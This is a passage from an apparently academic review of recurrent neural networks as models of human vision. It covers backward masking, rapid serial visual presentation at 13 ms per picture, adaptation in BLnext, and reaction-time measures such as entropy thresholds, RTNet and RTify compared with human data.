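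Rajaei and colleagues propose a way to reconcile the two. Lateral signals within an area are fast, while signals from later areas take longer to return. A mask at a short SOA might therefore interrupt mostly lateral processing, and one at a longer SOA mostly top-down processing. Sörensen and colleagues suggest a similar division, with lateral recurrence most important early on and while the input is changing quickly. One could test this in a network with both kinds of connection by removing one kind at a time, which should affect different parts of the masking curve.

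The direct test shows more about timing than about backgrounds. In it, scores rise more slowly on complex backgrounds, which should make these pictures more vulnerable to an early mask, but the clear interaction between background and processing time comes from the unmasked runs. The test also used only two target durations, which are too few to draw a masking curve. Because the mask immediately followed the target, a longer SOA always meant a longer exposure.

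None of these simulations tests whether a recurrent network can produce a type B curve. The attractor network's accuracy rose steadily with SOA, and the network with feedback also did better the later the mask came. The masks in these studies covered the target, whereas the late dip of a type B curve typically occurs with masks that flank it. A test could give a network the bars that Dijksterhuis and colleagues used, train it to judge which target is longer, and keep the target's duration fixed while the flanking bars appear at different time steps. Changing the flanking bars should make the dip shallower, as it did in people.

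### When the target disappears

BLresnet34 fails most clearly on trials without a mask. People who saw a target for 34 ms followed by a blank did as well as the network does after more than five steps with the picture still on. But when the target disappeared after two steps, the network gained only one step's worth of improvement before its score declined. The network can recognise a picture that stays on, and a mask can disrupt it, but unlike people on unmasked trials, it can't keep processing a picture that has disappeared.

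Tang and colleagues found the same ability in people. Those who saw fragments for 25 ms before a grey screen did almost as well as those who saw them for 150 ms. Most of the benefit of an unmasked trial therefore comes from the time after the picture has gone, and a model of masking has to explain how the brain uses this time.

Assigning fewer milliseconds to each step would improve the fit to unmasked trials but weaken the masking effect that the simulation is supposed to explain. If 34 ms corresponded to five or more steps instead of two, the network would reach the human level while the target was still on, but the mask would arrive after most of the improvement had taken place. With an eight-step target, the score fell after the target ended whether or not a mask followed.

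Sörensen and colleagues think the missing component is top-down recurrence, which could make a representation stronger and more stable, as attention does. Wyatte and colleagues make the related proposal that feedback can supply early areas with signals that the picture does not provide. Their simulation doesn't test whether this feedback is enough to maintain a representation after the picture disappears, because the picture stayed on throughout unmasked trials.

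The attractor layer shows that top-down connections are not strictly necessary, since its units all belong to one layer and continue to complete the object without further input. BLresnet34 lacks a state that persists. A good model would have a state that survives a blank screen but can still be displaced by an early mask. The attractor layer's state survives the blank, but how easily a mask displaces it depends on how the modeller feeds in the mask.

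The failure may also be due to training. Like BLnet, BLresnet34 learned from photographs that stayed on for all eight steps, so it never had to retain an image after it disappeared. Sörensen and colleagues suggest training future versions on changing sequences or videos. A simpler experiment would train the same network on targets shown for one or two steps and followed by a blank, with an answer still required at step eight. If the network learned to keep improving during the blank, lateral recurrence would be sufficient, and its training would explain the present failure. If it did not, the case for top-down connections would be much stronger.

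## Simulating rapid streams of images

In rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), pictures follow one another at the same place without a gap, so each picture masks the one before it. Networks like BLresnet34 soon stop improving once a blank screen replaces the target. RSVP suits them because another picture nearly always follows the target. It also allows shorter exposures than most single-target experiments, down to 13 ms per picture.

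### The dispute over 13 milliseconds

Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, showed 32 people streams of six unfamiliar photographs at 13, 27, 53 or 80 ms per picture. The participants had to say whether each stream contained a picture that matched a short description, such as "smiling couple" or "bear catching fish". Half read the description just before the stream and half just after. A quarter of the streams contained no matching picture. The target was never first or last, so other pictures always came before and after it.

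D-prime was above zero at every duration in both groups and fell gradually as the durations got shorter. Reading the description first helped a good deal at 80 ms but not at all at 13 ms. The results were similar with 12 pictures per stream, although average d-prime fell from 1.33 to 1.06. When people in the six-picture experiment correctly answered "yes", they were 73% accurate at picking the picture they had seen from two that fitted the description. When they had missed the target, their accuracy was at chance.

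Potter and colleagues cite an estimate that signals need at least 50 ms to travel from lower to higher visual areas and back. If recognition depended on this round trip, detection should collapse when pictures are shown for less than 50 ms. Detection did not collapse, so they attribute it to the feedforward sweep and conclude that conscious detection does not always require feedback. A defender of Lamme could agree that the sweep explains detection, since his theory already assigns categorisation to it, but still deny that detection can be conscious without feedback.

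Potter and colleagues' own explanation still includes some recurrence. People who read the description 200 ms after the stream must have kept something from several pictures in mind. Potter and colleagues suggest that local recurrent networks briefly hold the meaning of each picture after the feedforward sweep extracts it. They also say that their behavioural results "cannot entirely rule out feedback".

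Maguire and Howe (2016) suspected that the photographs were poor masks because many contained empty areas such as sky, which might have left parts of the target available to the brain for longer than 13 ms. They repeated the experiment with four kinds of mask and 16 people for each kind, and gave the description both before and after the stream. People again beat chance at 13 ms with photographs as masks, and also did so with random noise. They beat chance at 27 ms but not at 13 ms with overlapping coloured squares, and needed 53 ms with densely packed coloured lines. For the lines, a Bayesian analysis favoured a true d-prime of zero by about 12 to 1 at 13 ms and 5 to 1 at 27 ms.

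Lines masked the target more strongly than photographs at 13 ms, where d-prime was 0.60 lower with lines, but less strongly at 80 ms, where it was 1.19 higher. Maguire and Howe suggest that lines strongly drive cells in V1 and so disrupt the first stages of processing, while photographs drive later areas, where most of the processing of a longer-lasting target takes place. Competition may also contribute, because a stream of photographs contains six scenes to judge, compared with one in a stream of lines.

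Maguire and Howe acknowledge that a strong mask might also slow or disrupt feedforward processing, so failure with line masks doesn't show that recognition needs feedback. Nor does success with photographs rule out a need for feedback, since the brain may go on processing a weakly masked target after it has left the screen. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* reports MEG recordings from 17 people who watched streams at 17 or 34 ms per picture. Sörensen and colleagues cite it as evidence that visual cortex can represent several pictures at once, even at 17 ms each. A short exposure therefore doesn't guarantee brief processing. In a network, a modeller can at least check what remains of each picture at every step.

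### Scoring a network on a stream

For their 2023 simulations, Sörensen and colleagues used data from 36 people who had seen Potter's original streams at 13, 40, 80 or 160 ms per picture. Everyone read the description before the stream. Each person saw each stream once, at one of the four rates, so about nine people saw each stream at each rate. D-prime was about 0.5 at 13 ms and rose with duration.

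The number of time steps per picture represented its display time. At four steps per picture, for example, a network received each of the six photographs four times in a row, for a total of 24 steps. The main network was BLnext, the version of BLnet that carries its state from one picture to the next.

BLnext could not directly identify targets such as "smiling couple" or "grassy hills" because its weights were trained on ecoset, a collection of photographs in 565 categories that do not include these descriptions. The team instead compared the network's output with a prototype for each description, averaged from example pictures. They used the highest correlation during the stream, called the peak prototype correlation, as the network's evidence that the target had appeared.

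To compare this evidence with people's answers, the team converted both into d-prime:

people: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

network: d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The hit rate is the share of target streams to which people say "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the same share for streams without a target. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen target stream produces a higher peak than a randomly chosen stream without a target. A person who says "yes" to 60% of target streams and 40% of the others has a d-prime of about 0.5. A network with an AUC of 0.64 has the same d-prime.

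The choice of example pictures affects the network's score. An image search for "ranger" returned pictures of a football team, a profession and a car. To remove irrelevant results, the researchers kept the ten pictures whose outputs were closest to the average for two photographs from the human experiment, the target and the alternative that people later had to distinguish from it. The prototype made from these pictures therefore depends partly on the picture that the network has to detect, which may give the network an advantage. Prototypes made from 50 or 100 pictures lowered d-prime similarly for all the networks, so comparisons between networks are safer than claims that a network's d-prime equals a person's.

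### Resetting the network between pictures

The team compared BLnext with three networks that start afresh for every picture: BLnet itself, a feedforward network equivalent to a single pass through BLnet, and a larger feedforward network with as many parameters as BLnet. All three outperformed people at 13, 40 and 80 ms per picture. BLnet needed only one step per picture to do better than people did at 80 ms.

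Interference from neighbouring pictures must account for much of the difficulty people have with fast streams, because the pictures alone are not hard enough to explain it.

BLnext behaved more like people. Its d-prime rose gradually with the number of steps per picture and passed the human levels for 13, 40 and 80 ms. It never reached the human level for 160 ms, although the networks with a reset did. Sörensen and colleagues suggest that converting BLnet into BLnext may have harmed its performance over long periods, and that training a network with top-down connections might help.

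The agreement up to 80 ms is weaker evidence than it seems. Because a time step has no fixed length, any network whose d-prime climbs slowly from a low starting point will pass through the human levels at some point. The comparison can reveal a mismatch in range, such as a d-prime that starts too high, as in the networks with a reset, or ends too low, as in BLnext.

BLnext also differs from BLnet in its normalisation, not only in its memory. This change may make it respond poorly even to the first picture in a stream, before any carry-over has occurred. Running BLnext with a reset before each picture would separate the effect of the altered normalisation from the effect of interference.

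### How earlier pictures affect later ones

A network that keeps its state can be biased towards what it has just processed. Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021), in *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, studied this bias with gradually changing pictures. When people watch a drawing of a man's face turn slowly into a kneeling woman, their perception switches at a different picture from when they watch the sequence in reverse, an effect called perceptual hysteresis.

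The team trained small networks with lateral connections, top-down connections or both to recognise still images of handwritten digits. They then showed each network 45 sequences of 40 frames, in which one digit turned into another, such as a 9 into a 4. Each frame lasted one time step, and every sequence ran both forwards and backwards.

All the sequences produced hysteresis. In about half of them, the networks gave only the two expected digits, which allowed the distance between the forward and backward switching points to be measured. This distance averaged 9.4 frames with lateral connections alone, 8.9 with top-down connections alone and 5.9 with both. If the delay is equal in both directions, the network with lateral connections alone keeps giving the old digit for almost five steps. A simple filter that lags behind its input could not reproduce the networks' response curves, so the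 effect is more than a blurring of recent frames.

Ernst and colleagues suspect that the same carry-over limits how well recurrent networks recognise rapid sequences of unrelated pictures, but they did not test such sequences. The delay may well be shorter for unrelated pictures. A frame halfway between a 9 and a 4 supports both answers, so a small trace of earlier frames can determine which one the network gives. A photograph of a harbour offers little support for the picture of a smiling couple that came before it, so a trace of that earlier picture would probably have less effect.

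Because of hysteresis, one picture can impair recognition of the next, which is called forward masking. In a stream, both forward and backward masking affect the target. To separate the two effects in BLnext, a modeller could reset the network either just before or just after the target and compare the scores.

### Adaptation

A network that adds up evidence over time does well when a picture stays on, but in a fast stream it mixes evidence from different pictures. Sörensen and colleagues tested whether adaptation, which reduces a unit's response after recent activity, would help. They used a method that Vinken and colleagues had developed for a feedforward network in 2020. In simplified notation:

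a(t) = f [ x(t) − β · s(t) ]

s(t) = α · s(t−1) + (1 − α) · a(t−1)

Here a is the unit's activity, x is its total input, s is the suppression that has built up, and f sets negative values to zero. The constant β determines how strongly suppression affects the unit, and α determines how slowly the suppression changes. This is exponential adaptation, with α set to 0.96 and β to 0.7. Suppression builds up while the unit is active and decays when it is inactive.

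The other version, power-law adaptation, uses two suppression terms with different speeds. One again has an α of 0.96, and the other has an α of 0.75, so it builds up and fades much faster. Their sum approximates a power law, which changes quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Because there are two terms, β is only 0.15.

If a unit's activity stays at 1, exponential adaptation subtracts 0.05 from its input after two steps, and power-law adaptation subtracts 0.08. After eight steps the amounts are similar, at 0.20 and 0.18. After 40 steps, exponential adaptation subtracts 0.56, more than half of a constant signal of 1, while power-law adaptation subtracts 0.27 and eventually levels off at 0.30.

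Both exponential and power-law adaptation helped BLnext in fast streams. In a test with 500 streams of six ecoset pictures, networks with adaptation recognised more pictures at two or more steps per picture. Power-law adaptation helped most in slower streams. On Potter's streams, adaptation let BLnext reach a given d-prime with fewer steps per picture. As the number of steps increased, performance declined again with exponential adaptation but stayed high with power-law adaptation.

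Adaptation did not improve BLnet when the team reset the network before every picture, which suggests that it helps with streams by reducing interference from earlier pictures. Adaptation partly suppresses units that responded to the previous picture, so the next one stands out more, but it also makes the network's representation of a picture begin to fade before the picture disappears.

The team added adaptation to an already trained network. They took the constants for exponential adaptation unchanged from the earlier feedforward work, so they did not tune them to make BLnext resemble people. But all their sequential networks also had lateral connections. The comparison leaves out a feedforward network with adaptation, which would also carry some memory of earlier pictures.

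*Improved sensory representations as a result of temporal adaptation*, a later paper, compares adaptation with recurrence more directly, but on a different task. People recognise objects hidden in visual noise better after they have seen the same noise on its own. The researchers gave networks additive suppression, lateral recurrence or divisive normalisation, which divides a unit's response by a measure of recent activity. Mechanisms within the unit, such as additive suppression, best reproduced how the human benefit varied with the object's contrast. Divisive normalisation worked best when the position of the noise shifted. BLnext uses additive suppression, so the finding supports its use as a model of adaptation, but it does not concern rapid streams. Sörensen has continued this research with a poster on recent sensory history and object categorisation, listed in the Vision Sciences Society's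 *Object Recognition* (2025) session.

### Which streams people find hard

Average d-prime doesn't show whether people and networks succeed on the same streams, so Sörensen and colleagues calculated the share of people who answered "yes" for each stream and rate, then correlated these shares with the network's peak prototype correlations. They included streams with and without targets, so a network scored higher if it also produced strong evidence on streams where people falsely reported a target.

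People disagree, which limits how well any network can predict their answers. The team estimated this limit by correlating each person's answers with the average of everyone else's. At 13 ms per picture, the recurrent networks reached or exceeded the limit at their best number of steps. No network reached it at 40 or 80 ms. People's answers are less consistent when they can barely detect the target, which lowers the limit, so the result at 13 ms does not necessarily mean that the networks explain fast vision better.

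The team then looked for the number of steps per picture that best predicted people's answers at each rate. For BLnext, with or without adaptation, this number increased as picture duration rose from 13 to 40 to 80 ms. For BLnet with a reset, it decreased, though irregularly. This is the main evidence from individual streams for carrying state between pictures. It is stronger evidence than the match in average d-prime, because the number of steps that best predicts individual answers need not increase with duration just because performance does.

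This covers only three durations, though, and three different numbers of steps in random order would increase with duration one time in six. The versions of BLnext also share their trained weights, so their agreement with each other is not independent confirmation. At a given duration, the number of steps that best predicts individual answers can differ from the number that best matches average d-prime.

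Overall, BLnext predicted which streams people found hard no better than BLnet with a reset. Both predicted this better than the feedforward networks, including the one with as many parameters. Recurrence therefore improved prediction whether or not the network carried anything from one picture to the next. Much of that improvement must come from how recurrence changes the response to a single picture. Interference explains the average difficulty of fast streams better than it explains why some are harder than others.

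### Deeper networks and different training

In the follow-up, Sörensen and colleagues tested whether lateral recurrence could account for human performance at 160 ms if the network recognised objects better and was more stable over time. They ran the same streams through the BLresnets and several versions of BLnext.

| Network | Training pictures | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| BLnext | ecoset | Covers the levels for 13 to 80 ms, too low for 160 ms |
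| BLnext | ImageNet | Lower throughout, at chance with one step per picture |
| BLnext from retrained BLnet | ImageNet | Too low at the fastest rates, no gain beyond six steps |
| BLresnet18 | ImageNet | Covers the levels for 13 to 80 ms, just short of 160 ms |
| BLresnet34 | ImageNet | Reaches the level for 160 ms, too high for 13 ms |

BLresnet34 reaches human performance at 160 ms, which shows that a network does not need top-down connections to do so. BLnext's failure at that duration was specific to BLnext. But BLresnet34 outperforms people at 13 ms even with the fewest steps, so it fails to match them at the shortest duration instead of the longest. None of the networks covers all four levels of human performance.

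A more accurate network is not necessarily a better model of human vision. BLresnet34 is the most accurate of these networks on ImageNet, and greater accuracy raises performance at every rate, including the one where people do worst. One remedy would be to slow the response of its units, so that a picture shown for a single step produces only a weak signal. This might lower performance at 13 ms but not at 160 ms.

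The training pictures mattered as much as the network's design. The ecoset and ImageNet versions of BLnext in the first two rows have the same structure and training procedure, yet only the ecoset version detected targets with one step per picture. Sörensen and colleagues suggest that ecoset's smaller number of categories helped. The prototype is a pattern across the output categories, so the test is in effect different for a network with 565 outputs than for one with 1,000. Sörensen and colleagues also describe ecoset as closer to what people encounter in everyday life, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Comparing prototypes from the layer before the output would remove the difference in the number of categories.

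The version made from the retrained BLnet, the least stable of these networks, shows why stability matters in slow streams. Its d-prime stopped rising after six steps per picture, whereas people would have continued to improve with more time.

### Whether one step is a feedforward sweep

The ecoset-trained BLnext performed above chance at one step per picture. Sörensen and colleagues treat this as a proof of principle that a feedforward sweep can be enough to detect a target at 13 ms, as Potter and colleagues proposed. They think further recurrent steps explain why people do better with longer exposures.

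The team's test with 500 streams of ecoset pictures gave a less favourable result. They checked whether the correct category was among the network's five highest scores while each picture was shown. With one step per picture, BLnext was only slightly above chance, and they conclude that feedforward processing alone might not be enough for this task. When they reset the network for each picture, it recognised the same pictures well after a single step.

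The two results are compatible because the tasks have different requirements. To pass the ecoset test, the network must rank the correct category above at least 560 others. To detect a described target, it only needs its match with one known category to tend to be higher when the target is present, and a faint trace can be enough for that. The one-step result supports the claim that a single pass can detect whether a particular kind of picture appeared, but not that it can recognize whatever appears in a stream.

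The peak prototype correlation suits only people who know what to look for during the stream, so it leaves half of Potter's experiment unexplained. People who learned the description only after the stream could not compare each picture with it as the picture appeared, yet at 13 ms they did at least as well as people who read it first. To simulate their condition, a modeller would have to read the answer from the network's state after the stream has ended.

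The network is also not purely feedforward at one step per picture. From the second picture onwards, the lateral connections bring in activity from the previous step. The target is never the first picture, so the network always mixes it with what came before. The target's trace can also pass through the lateral connections into the next step, where the peak may occur. Repeating the streams with the lateral connections switched off would show whether these connections help or harm detection at this rate.

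Maguire and Howe's masks would provide a harder test, because the simulations surrounded the target only with photographs, the condition in which people succeed at 13 ms. If coloured lines replaced the other five photographs, a good model's d-prime should fall close to zero at the step counts that represent 13 and 27 ms, but at 80 ms it should be higher than with photographs. The modeller could set the number of steps for each duration using the photograph streams and then change only the masks, so that the time scale could not be adjusted to fit the new results.

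## Deriving reaction times and speed-accuracy tradeoffs

Masks and rapid image streams limit how long a picture is available to the eye. Reaction-time experiments usually leave the picture on long enough to see clearly and instead measure how long people take to answer. Some pictures consistently take longer than others, and people make more mistakes when they have to hurry. A feedforward network does the same amount of work for every picture, so by default it reproduces neither effect. A recurrent network gives an answer at every time step, so the modeller only needs a rule for choosing which step counts as its response.

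### Stopping at a threshold

Spoerer and colleagues based their rule on entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probabilities over the possible answers. With p for the probability of each category:

entropy = −Σ p · log₂ p

Entropy is zero when one category has a probability of 1. It is highest when all categories are equally likely, reaching 1 bit with two categories. The network runs until its entropy falls below a threshold, and its reaction time is the number of steps taken.

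Suppose a network has to decide whether a picture shows something animate or inanimate and can run for up to four steps. The table gives made-up probabilities for the correct answer, with the entropy of each output in bits.

| Step | Easy picture: probability | Easy picture: entropy | Hard picture: probability | Hard picture: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
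| 3 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the network responds to the easy picture at step 3, when the probability of the correct answer is 0.90. With a threshold of 0.3, it responds at step 4, when the probability has risen to 0.96. Lowering the threshold therefore trades speed for accuracy, and represents a person taking more care instead of hurrying.

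The hard picture reaches neither threshold. Spoerer and colleagues use the last step as the reaction time when this happens, so the hard picture gets a time of 4 with either threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the network is slower on the hard picture than on the other one, but with a threshold of 0.3 it is equally slow on both. The threshold affects which pictures seem to differ in reaction time as well as how fast the network is overall.

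Whether the network reaches a threshold also depends on the readout. When BLnet named objects in photographs, the team applied the threshold to the average of all its answers so far. For the easy picture above, these averages are 0.60, 0.68, 0.75 and 0.80, and the entropy is still 0.72 at step 4, so the network would miss both thresholds. A threshold therefore means little unless the readout is also specified.

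Spoerer and colleagues varied the threshold on ImageNet and ecoset and plotted BLnet's accuracy against the average amount of computation it used, which is proportional to its reaction time. Accuracy rose with computation and then levelled off. Each feedforward network uses a fixed amount of computation, so it gives a single point, and these points fell almost exactly on BLnet's curve. The only significant difference was on ImageNet, where the smallest feedforward network scored 58.42% and BLnet scored 57.71% with the same amount of computation.

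BLnet is about as accurate as feedforward networks that use as much computation because it can stop at different times for different pictures. When it ran for the same number of steps on every picture, it was somewhat less accurate than a comparable feedforward network. With one of the thresholds, it classified about half of the pictures quickly and had more steps available for the rest.

### Predicting which pictures take longer

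To compare these times with people's, Spoerer and colleagues showed 20 people 96 photographs of isolated objects on a grey background. Each photograph appeared six times, for 500 ms each time, and people pressed one key for animate and another for inanimate as quickly and accurately as they could. They made very few mistakes (median accuracy was 100% for 91 of the 96 photographs), so the photographs differed mainly in how long people took to respond.

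BLnet had learned to name hundreds of categories, so the team trained a new readout on 899 other pictures to distinguish animate from inanimate objects. They then chose the entropy threshold that gave the highest correlation between the network's reaction times and people's. Testing this threshold on the same data would have overstated the match, so they left out one picture and one person, chose the threshold using the other 95 pictures and 19 people, and predicted the missing person's time for the missing picture. They repeated this for every combination of picture and person.

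To get reaction times from feedforward networks, the team attached eight readouts at successive depths and recorded which one first fell below the threshold. This tests the idea that people respond to easy pictures before the feedforward sweep finishes. The comparison included several well-known networks and an unrolled version of BLnet, which performs the same sequence of operations but has separate weights for each step.

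BLnet predicted human reaction times better than all the feedforward networks when trained on ecoset, and better than all but two of them when trained on ImageNet. Every network predicted a person's reaction times less well than the average of the other 19 people's times did. The unrolled network recognised objects more accurately than BLnet but predicted reaction times less well, and Spoerer and colleagues suggest that using the same connections repeatedly may be important for explaining human reaction times.

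However, no feedforward network predicted human times significantly better than a BLnet with random weights. Training did help, since the ecoset version beat the random one. But a network that has never learned to recognise anything should not be so hard to beat, and the readout may be part of the explanation. Both the trained and untrained BLnets had a readout that carried over its own previous answer:

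y(t) = σ [ α · y(t−1) + w · x(t) + b ]

Here y(t) is the probability of "animate" at step t, x(t) is a summary of the network's activity, w contains the readout's weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. α determines how much the previous answer counts. The feedforward networks, including the unrolled one, had a separate readout at each depth and no α.

The recurrent networks could therefore build up evidence outside their visual layers, which the feedforward networks could not. A readout with an α above zero is a simple accumulator, a component that adds up evidence until there is enough for a decision. Spoerer and colleagues, however, consider BLnet's lack of need for an external accumulator an advantage. Rerunning BLnet with α set to zero would show how much of its lead comes from the visual layers.

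Sörensen and colleagues used the same human data to test their own networks. Most of the networks with stable lateral recurrence predicted the reaction times about equally well, but only BLresnet34 had shown the human pattern of improving most on complex backgrounds. Success on the animacy task is therefore weak evidence that a network will resemble people in a masking experiment.

A very accurate network can also correlate poorly with human reaction times simply because its own times barely vary. If it is almost certain about nearly every picture after one step, nearly all its reaction times are 1. People can identify two pictures correctly and still take 450 ms for one and 550 ms for the other, but a network that counts whole steps would usually give both the same time. The correlation then depends on the few pictures that take the network more than one step.

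A low correlation from a network near ceiling accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its recurrent processing differs from people's. One remedy is to attach the readout to an earlier layer, where animate and inanimate objects are harder to tell apart, so that the answers spread over more steps. If the correlation then rises, the ceiling was at least partly responsible for the low value.

### The area under the uncertainty curve

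BLnet's reaction times can take only eight values because it runs for eight steps. Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, developed a graded measure that needs no threshold. Their network has lateral connections, and it produces an amount of evidence for each category. They trained it with a method called evidential deep learning, in which the uncertainty for K categories is:

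uncertainty = K / (K + total evidence)

With two categories, the uncertainty is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.25 when the total evidence is 6. The network's reaction-time measure is the area under the curve of uncertainty over time. Suppose the uncertainty over five steps is 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for an easy picture, and 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 for a hard one. The values sum to areas of 1.9 and 3.6, so the measure predicts a slower response to the hard picture.

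The researchers didn't use human reaction times to train the network or calculate the measure, so a correlation with human times can't come from a threshold fitted to those times. But the measure doesn't specify when the network answers, so it can't simulate what happens when people have to respond sooner.

The measure also requires a network that remains stable over a long run. Goetschalckx and colleagues trained their network with the method of Linsley and colleagues, which pushes it towards a settled state, and ran it for 40 steps, or 80 for mazes. They scored only the network's final answer during training, so the network could take more or less time to settle depending on the picture. They tested the measure on four tasks.

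| Task | Network's accuracy | What increased the area | Correlation with human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two dots on the same object? | 98% | Longer or narrower routes between the dots | 0.31 |
| Which basket will a bouncing ball fall into? | 84% | Layouts where a small change could alter the outcome | 0.31 |
| Does a path connect two points in a maze? | 99% | Longer paths | No direct comparison |
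| Is a scene natural or manmade? | 73% | Scenes that are hard to classify | 0.19 |

The correlations are modest, with 0.31 accounting for about 10% of the variation in human times and 0.19 for less than 4%. In the first task, the network's activity started at the two dots and gradually spread until it filled the object, although the training had only rewarded correct yes-or-no answers. People also take longer when the dots are farther apart within an object. A distance that took account of narrow regions and nearby edges predicted the network's measure much better than the straight-line distance did (r = 0.80 against 0.45).

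The network behaved less like people in the mazes. People take longer when a path has more T-junctions, but the number of junctions had no detectable effect on the network. Goetschalckx and colleagues suggest that the network may be able to explore many paths at once.

Deciding whether two dots lie on the same object requires grouping, which Lamme attributes to recurrent processing. The task is therefore more relevant to his theory than sorting pictures into animate and inanimate, which he thinks the feedforward sweep can do. But the study doesn't show that the human-like reaction times require recurrence. The team excluded feedforward networks from the comparison because these networks have no time course of their own and did poorly on harder versions of the dot task. The team also excluded a vision transformer, which lacks recurrent dynamics too but handled the harder versions.

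### Average times and distributions

All the comparisons so far use one number per picture. An average hides how much people's reaction times to the same picture vary from one occasion to the next. Ten answers that all take 600 ms have the same average as eight that take 500 ms and two that take 1,000 ms. Human reaction times typically have a long tail of slow responses, and a good model of decision-making should reproduce it. BLnet always gives the same answer to the same picture at the same step, so it can't produce a distribution of reaction times for a single picture.

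Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, added two features to a feedforward network to produce this variation. RTNet has the structure of AlexNet, but training gives each weight a range of plausible values instead of one fixed value. The network processes a picture repeatedly and draws new weights from these ranges for every pass. It keeps a running total of the outputs for each possible answer and responds when one total reaches a threshold.

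With a threshold of 3, four passes might add 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 to the correct answer's total, bringing it to 3.2. Another run on the same picture might add 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, taking five passes to reach the threshold. If noise adds enough to a wrong answer's total, that answer can reach the threshold first. A lower threshold makes RTNet respond faster but leaves it fewer passes to average out the noise.

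To test RTNet, the team asked 60 people to identify handwritten digits from 1 to 8, partly obscured by visual noise. Each of the 480 images appeared twice, for 300 ms each time. Half of the images had more noise than the others, and the instructions emphasized speed in some trials and accuracy in others. The team trained 60 copies each of RTNet, BLnet and two other networks. They adjusted the noise in the images until each network was about as accurate as people, and set its decision thresholds to match human accuracy under each instruction.

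People gave different answers to the same image 36% of the time. RTNet did so 20% of the time and BLnet never did. Like people, both networks were slower on difficult images and when they made errors. Both became faster but less accurate with a threshold that favoured speed. Their reaction time distributions differed more in shape. RTNet's had a tail of slow responses, as people's did, while BLnet's often had two peaks or a tail of fast responses.

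RTNet also predicted people's responses to individual images better than BLnet did. The benchmark was how well the average of the other 59 people predicted a person's responses. For reaction times, RTNet reached 79.6% of this benchmark and BLnet 64.4%. For accuracy, RTNet reached 62.5%, while BLnet's predictions had a slight negative correlation with people's answers.

Rafiei and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of repeated answers was bound to favour RTNet, since it was the only network with a source of randomness. They think adding noise to the other networks' weights would reduce their accuracy more than RTNet's, because only RTNet averages over many noisy passes. But one could add an accumulator to BLnet along with the noise. Without a test of that version, RTNet's better results can't be attributed to its lack of recurrent visual processing, since they may come entirely from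 the noise and accumulation.

### Recurrence in vision and in decisions

RTNet keeps only its running totals from one pass to the next, and nothing in its visual layers. Rafiei and colleagues call the lack of recurrence a critical limitation of RTNet as a model of the brain, though they note that its accumulator can be thought of as a recurrent network. Researchers have observed this kind of accumulation in parietal and frontal cortex and in subcortical areas. Human-like reaction times could therefore come from the decision stage, without the recurrence in visual cortex that Lamme links to seeing.

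*A temporal hierarchical feedforward model explains both the time and the accuracy* (2021) gives another account of recognition times, based on feedforward visual processing. Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) compared recurrent and feedforward visual networks more directly in *RTify* by testing both on the same human data.

RTify takes a network that can already recognise objects, leaves its weights unchanged, and learns when it should stop. At each step, a small trained function converts the network's state into an amount of evidence e. The evidence adds up until it exceeds a learned threshold θ:

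Φ(t) = e(1) + e(2) + … + e(t)

reaction time = the first t at which Φ(t) > θ

Training a network requires knowing how a small change in each weight would affect the result. But reaction times are whole numbers of steps, so a small change usually has no effect at all and occasionally causes a sudden jump. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by treating the evidence as if it rose in a straight line between steps. This gives an approximate slope:

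change in reaction time ≈ change in θ / [Φ(t) − Φ(t−1)]

If the evidence is growing by 0.5 per step, raising the threshold by 0.1 delays the answer by about 0.2 steps. A similar formula applies to changes in the weights that produce the evidence.

RTify was trained in two ways. One used human reaction times directly. The other used no human data but penalised the network for taking longer, so it had to balance speed against accuracy.

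The team first tested RTify on a task in which people watch a field of moving dots and judge the direction that some of them share. The data covered 21 people and about 40,000 trials. When trained on human reaction times, RTify matched the full distributions of times for correct and incorrect responses better than an entropy threshold did, however many dots moved together. When the team trained it only on the times of correct responses, its accuracy also came close to people's. A network doesn't need internal noise to produce varied reaction times in this task, because the dots move differently on every trial.

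For object recognition, Cheng and colleagues used the average response times of 88 people to pictures from ten categories. They tested a recurrent network, CORnet-S, and a feedforward one, VGG-19. Since VGG-19 has no time course, they connected its output to a recurrent decision module based on the Wong-Wang model of neural decision-making. The module has a population of units for each category. The populations compete as they accumulate evidence, and the first to reach a threshold determines the answer.

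| Visual network | How it gets a reaction time | Trained on human times? | Correlation with human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | RTify accumulator | Yes | 0.51 |
| Feedforward | Recurrent decision module | Yes | 0.49 |
| Recurrent | RTify accumulator with a penalty for time | No | 0.40 |
| Recurrent | Uncertainty measure of Goetschalckx and colleagues | No | 0.36 |

The first two rows suggest that recurrence in the decision stage can predict people's average reaction times for different pictures almost as well as recurrence in the visual layers. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the feedforward network was also more accurate (81.6% against 75.2%) and the decision modules differed. But the results make it hard to argue from reaction times alone that the visual layers must be recurrent.

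The last two rows differ more than they appear to. The uncertainty measure's correlation depended on a small number of very uncertain cases. When Cheng and colleagues excluded the highest values, it fell to 0.05, while the correlation for RTify with a time penalty stayed at 0.41. They also point out that uncertainty and reaction time are different, and can change in opposite directions in some experiments.

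Spoerer and colleagues argue that recurrence belongs in visual processing. They think people take longer on a hard picture because interpreting it requires more processing, not because they have to average a weaker, noisier signal for longer. In RTNet, by contrast, every pass over a picture produces the same information apart from random variation, so extra time only improves the average.

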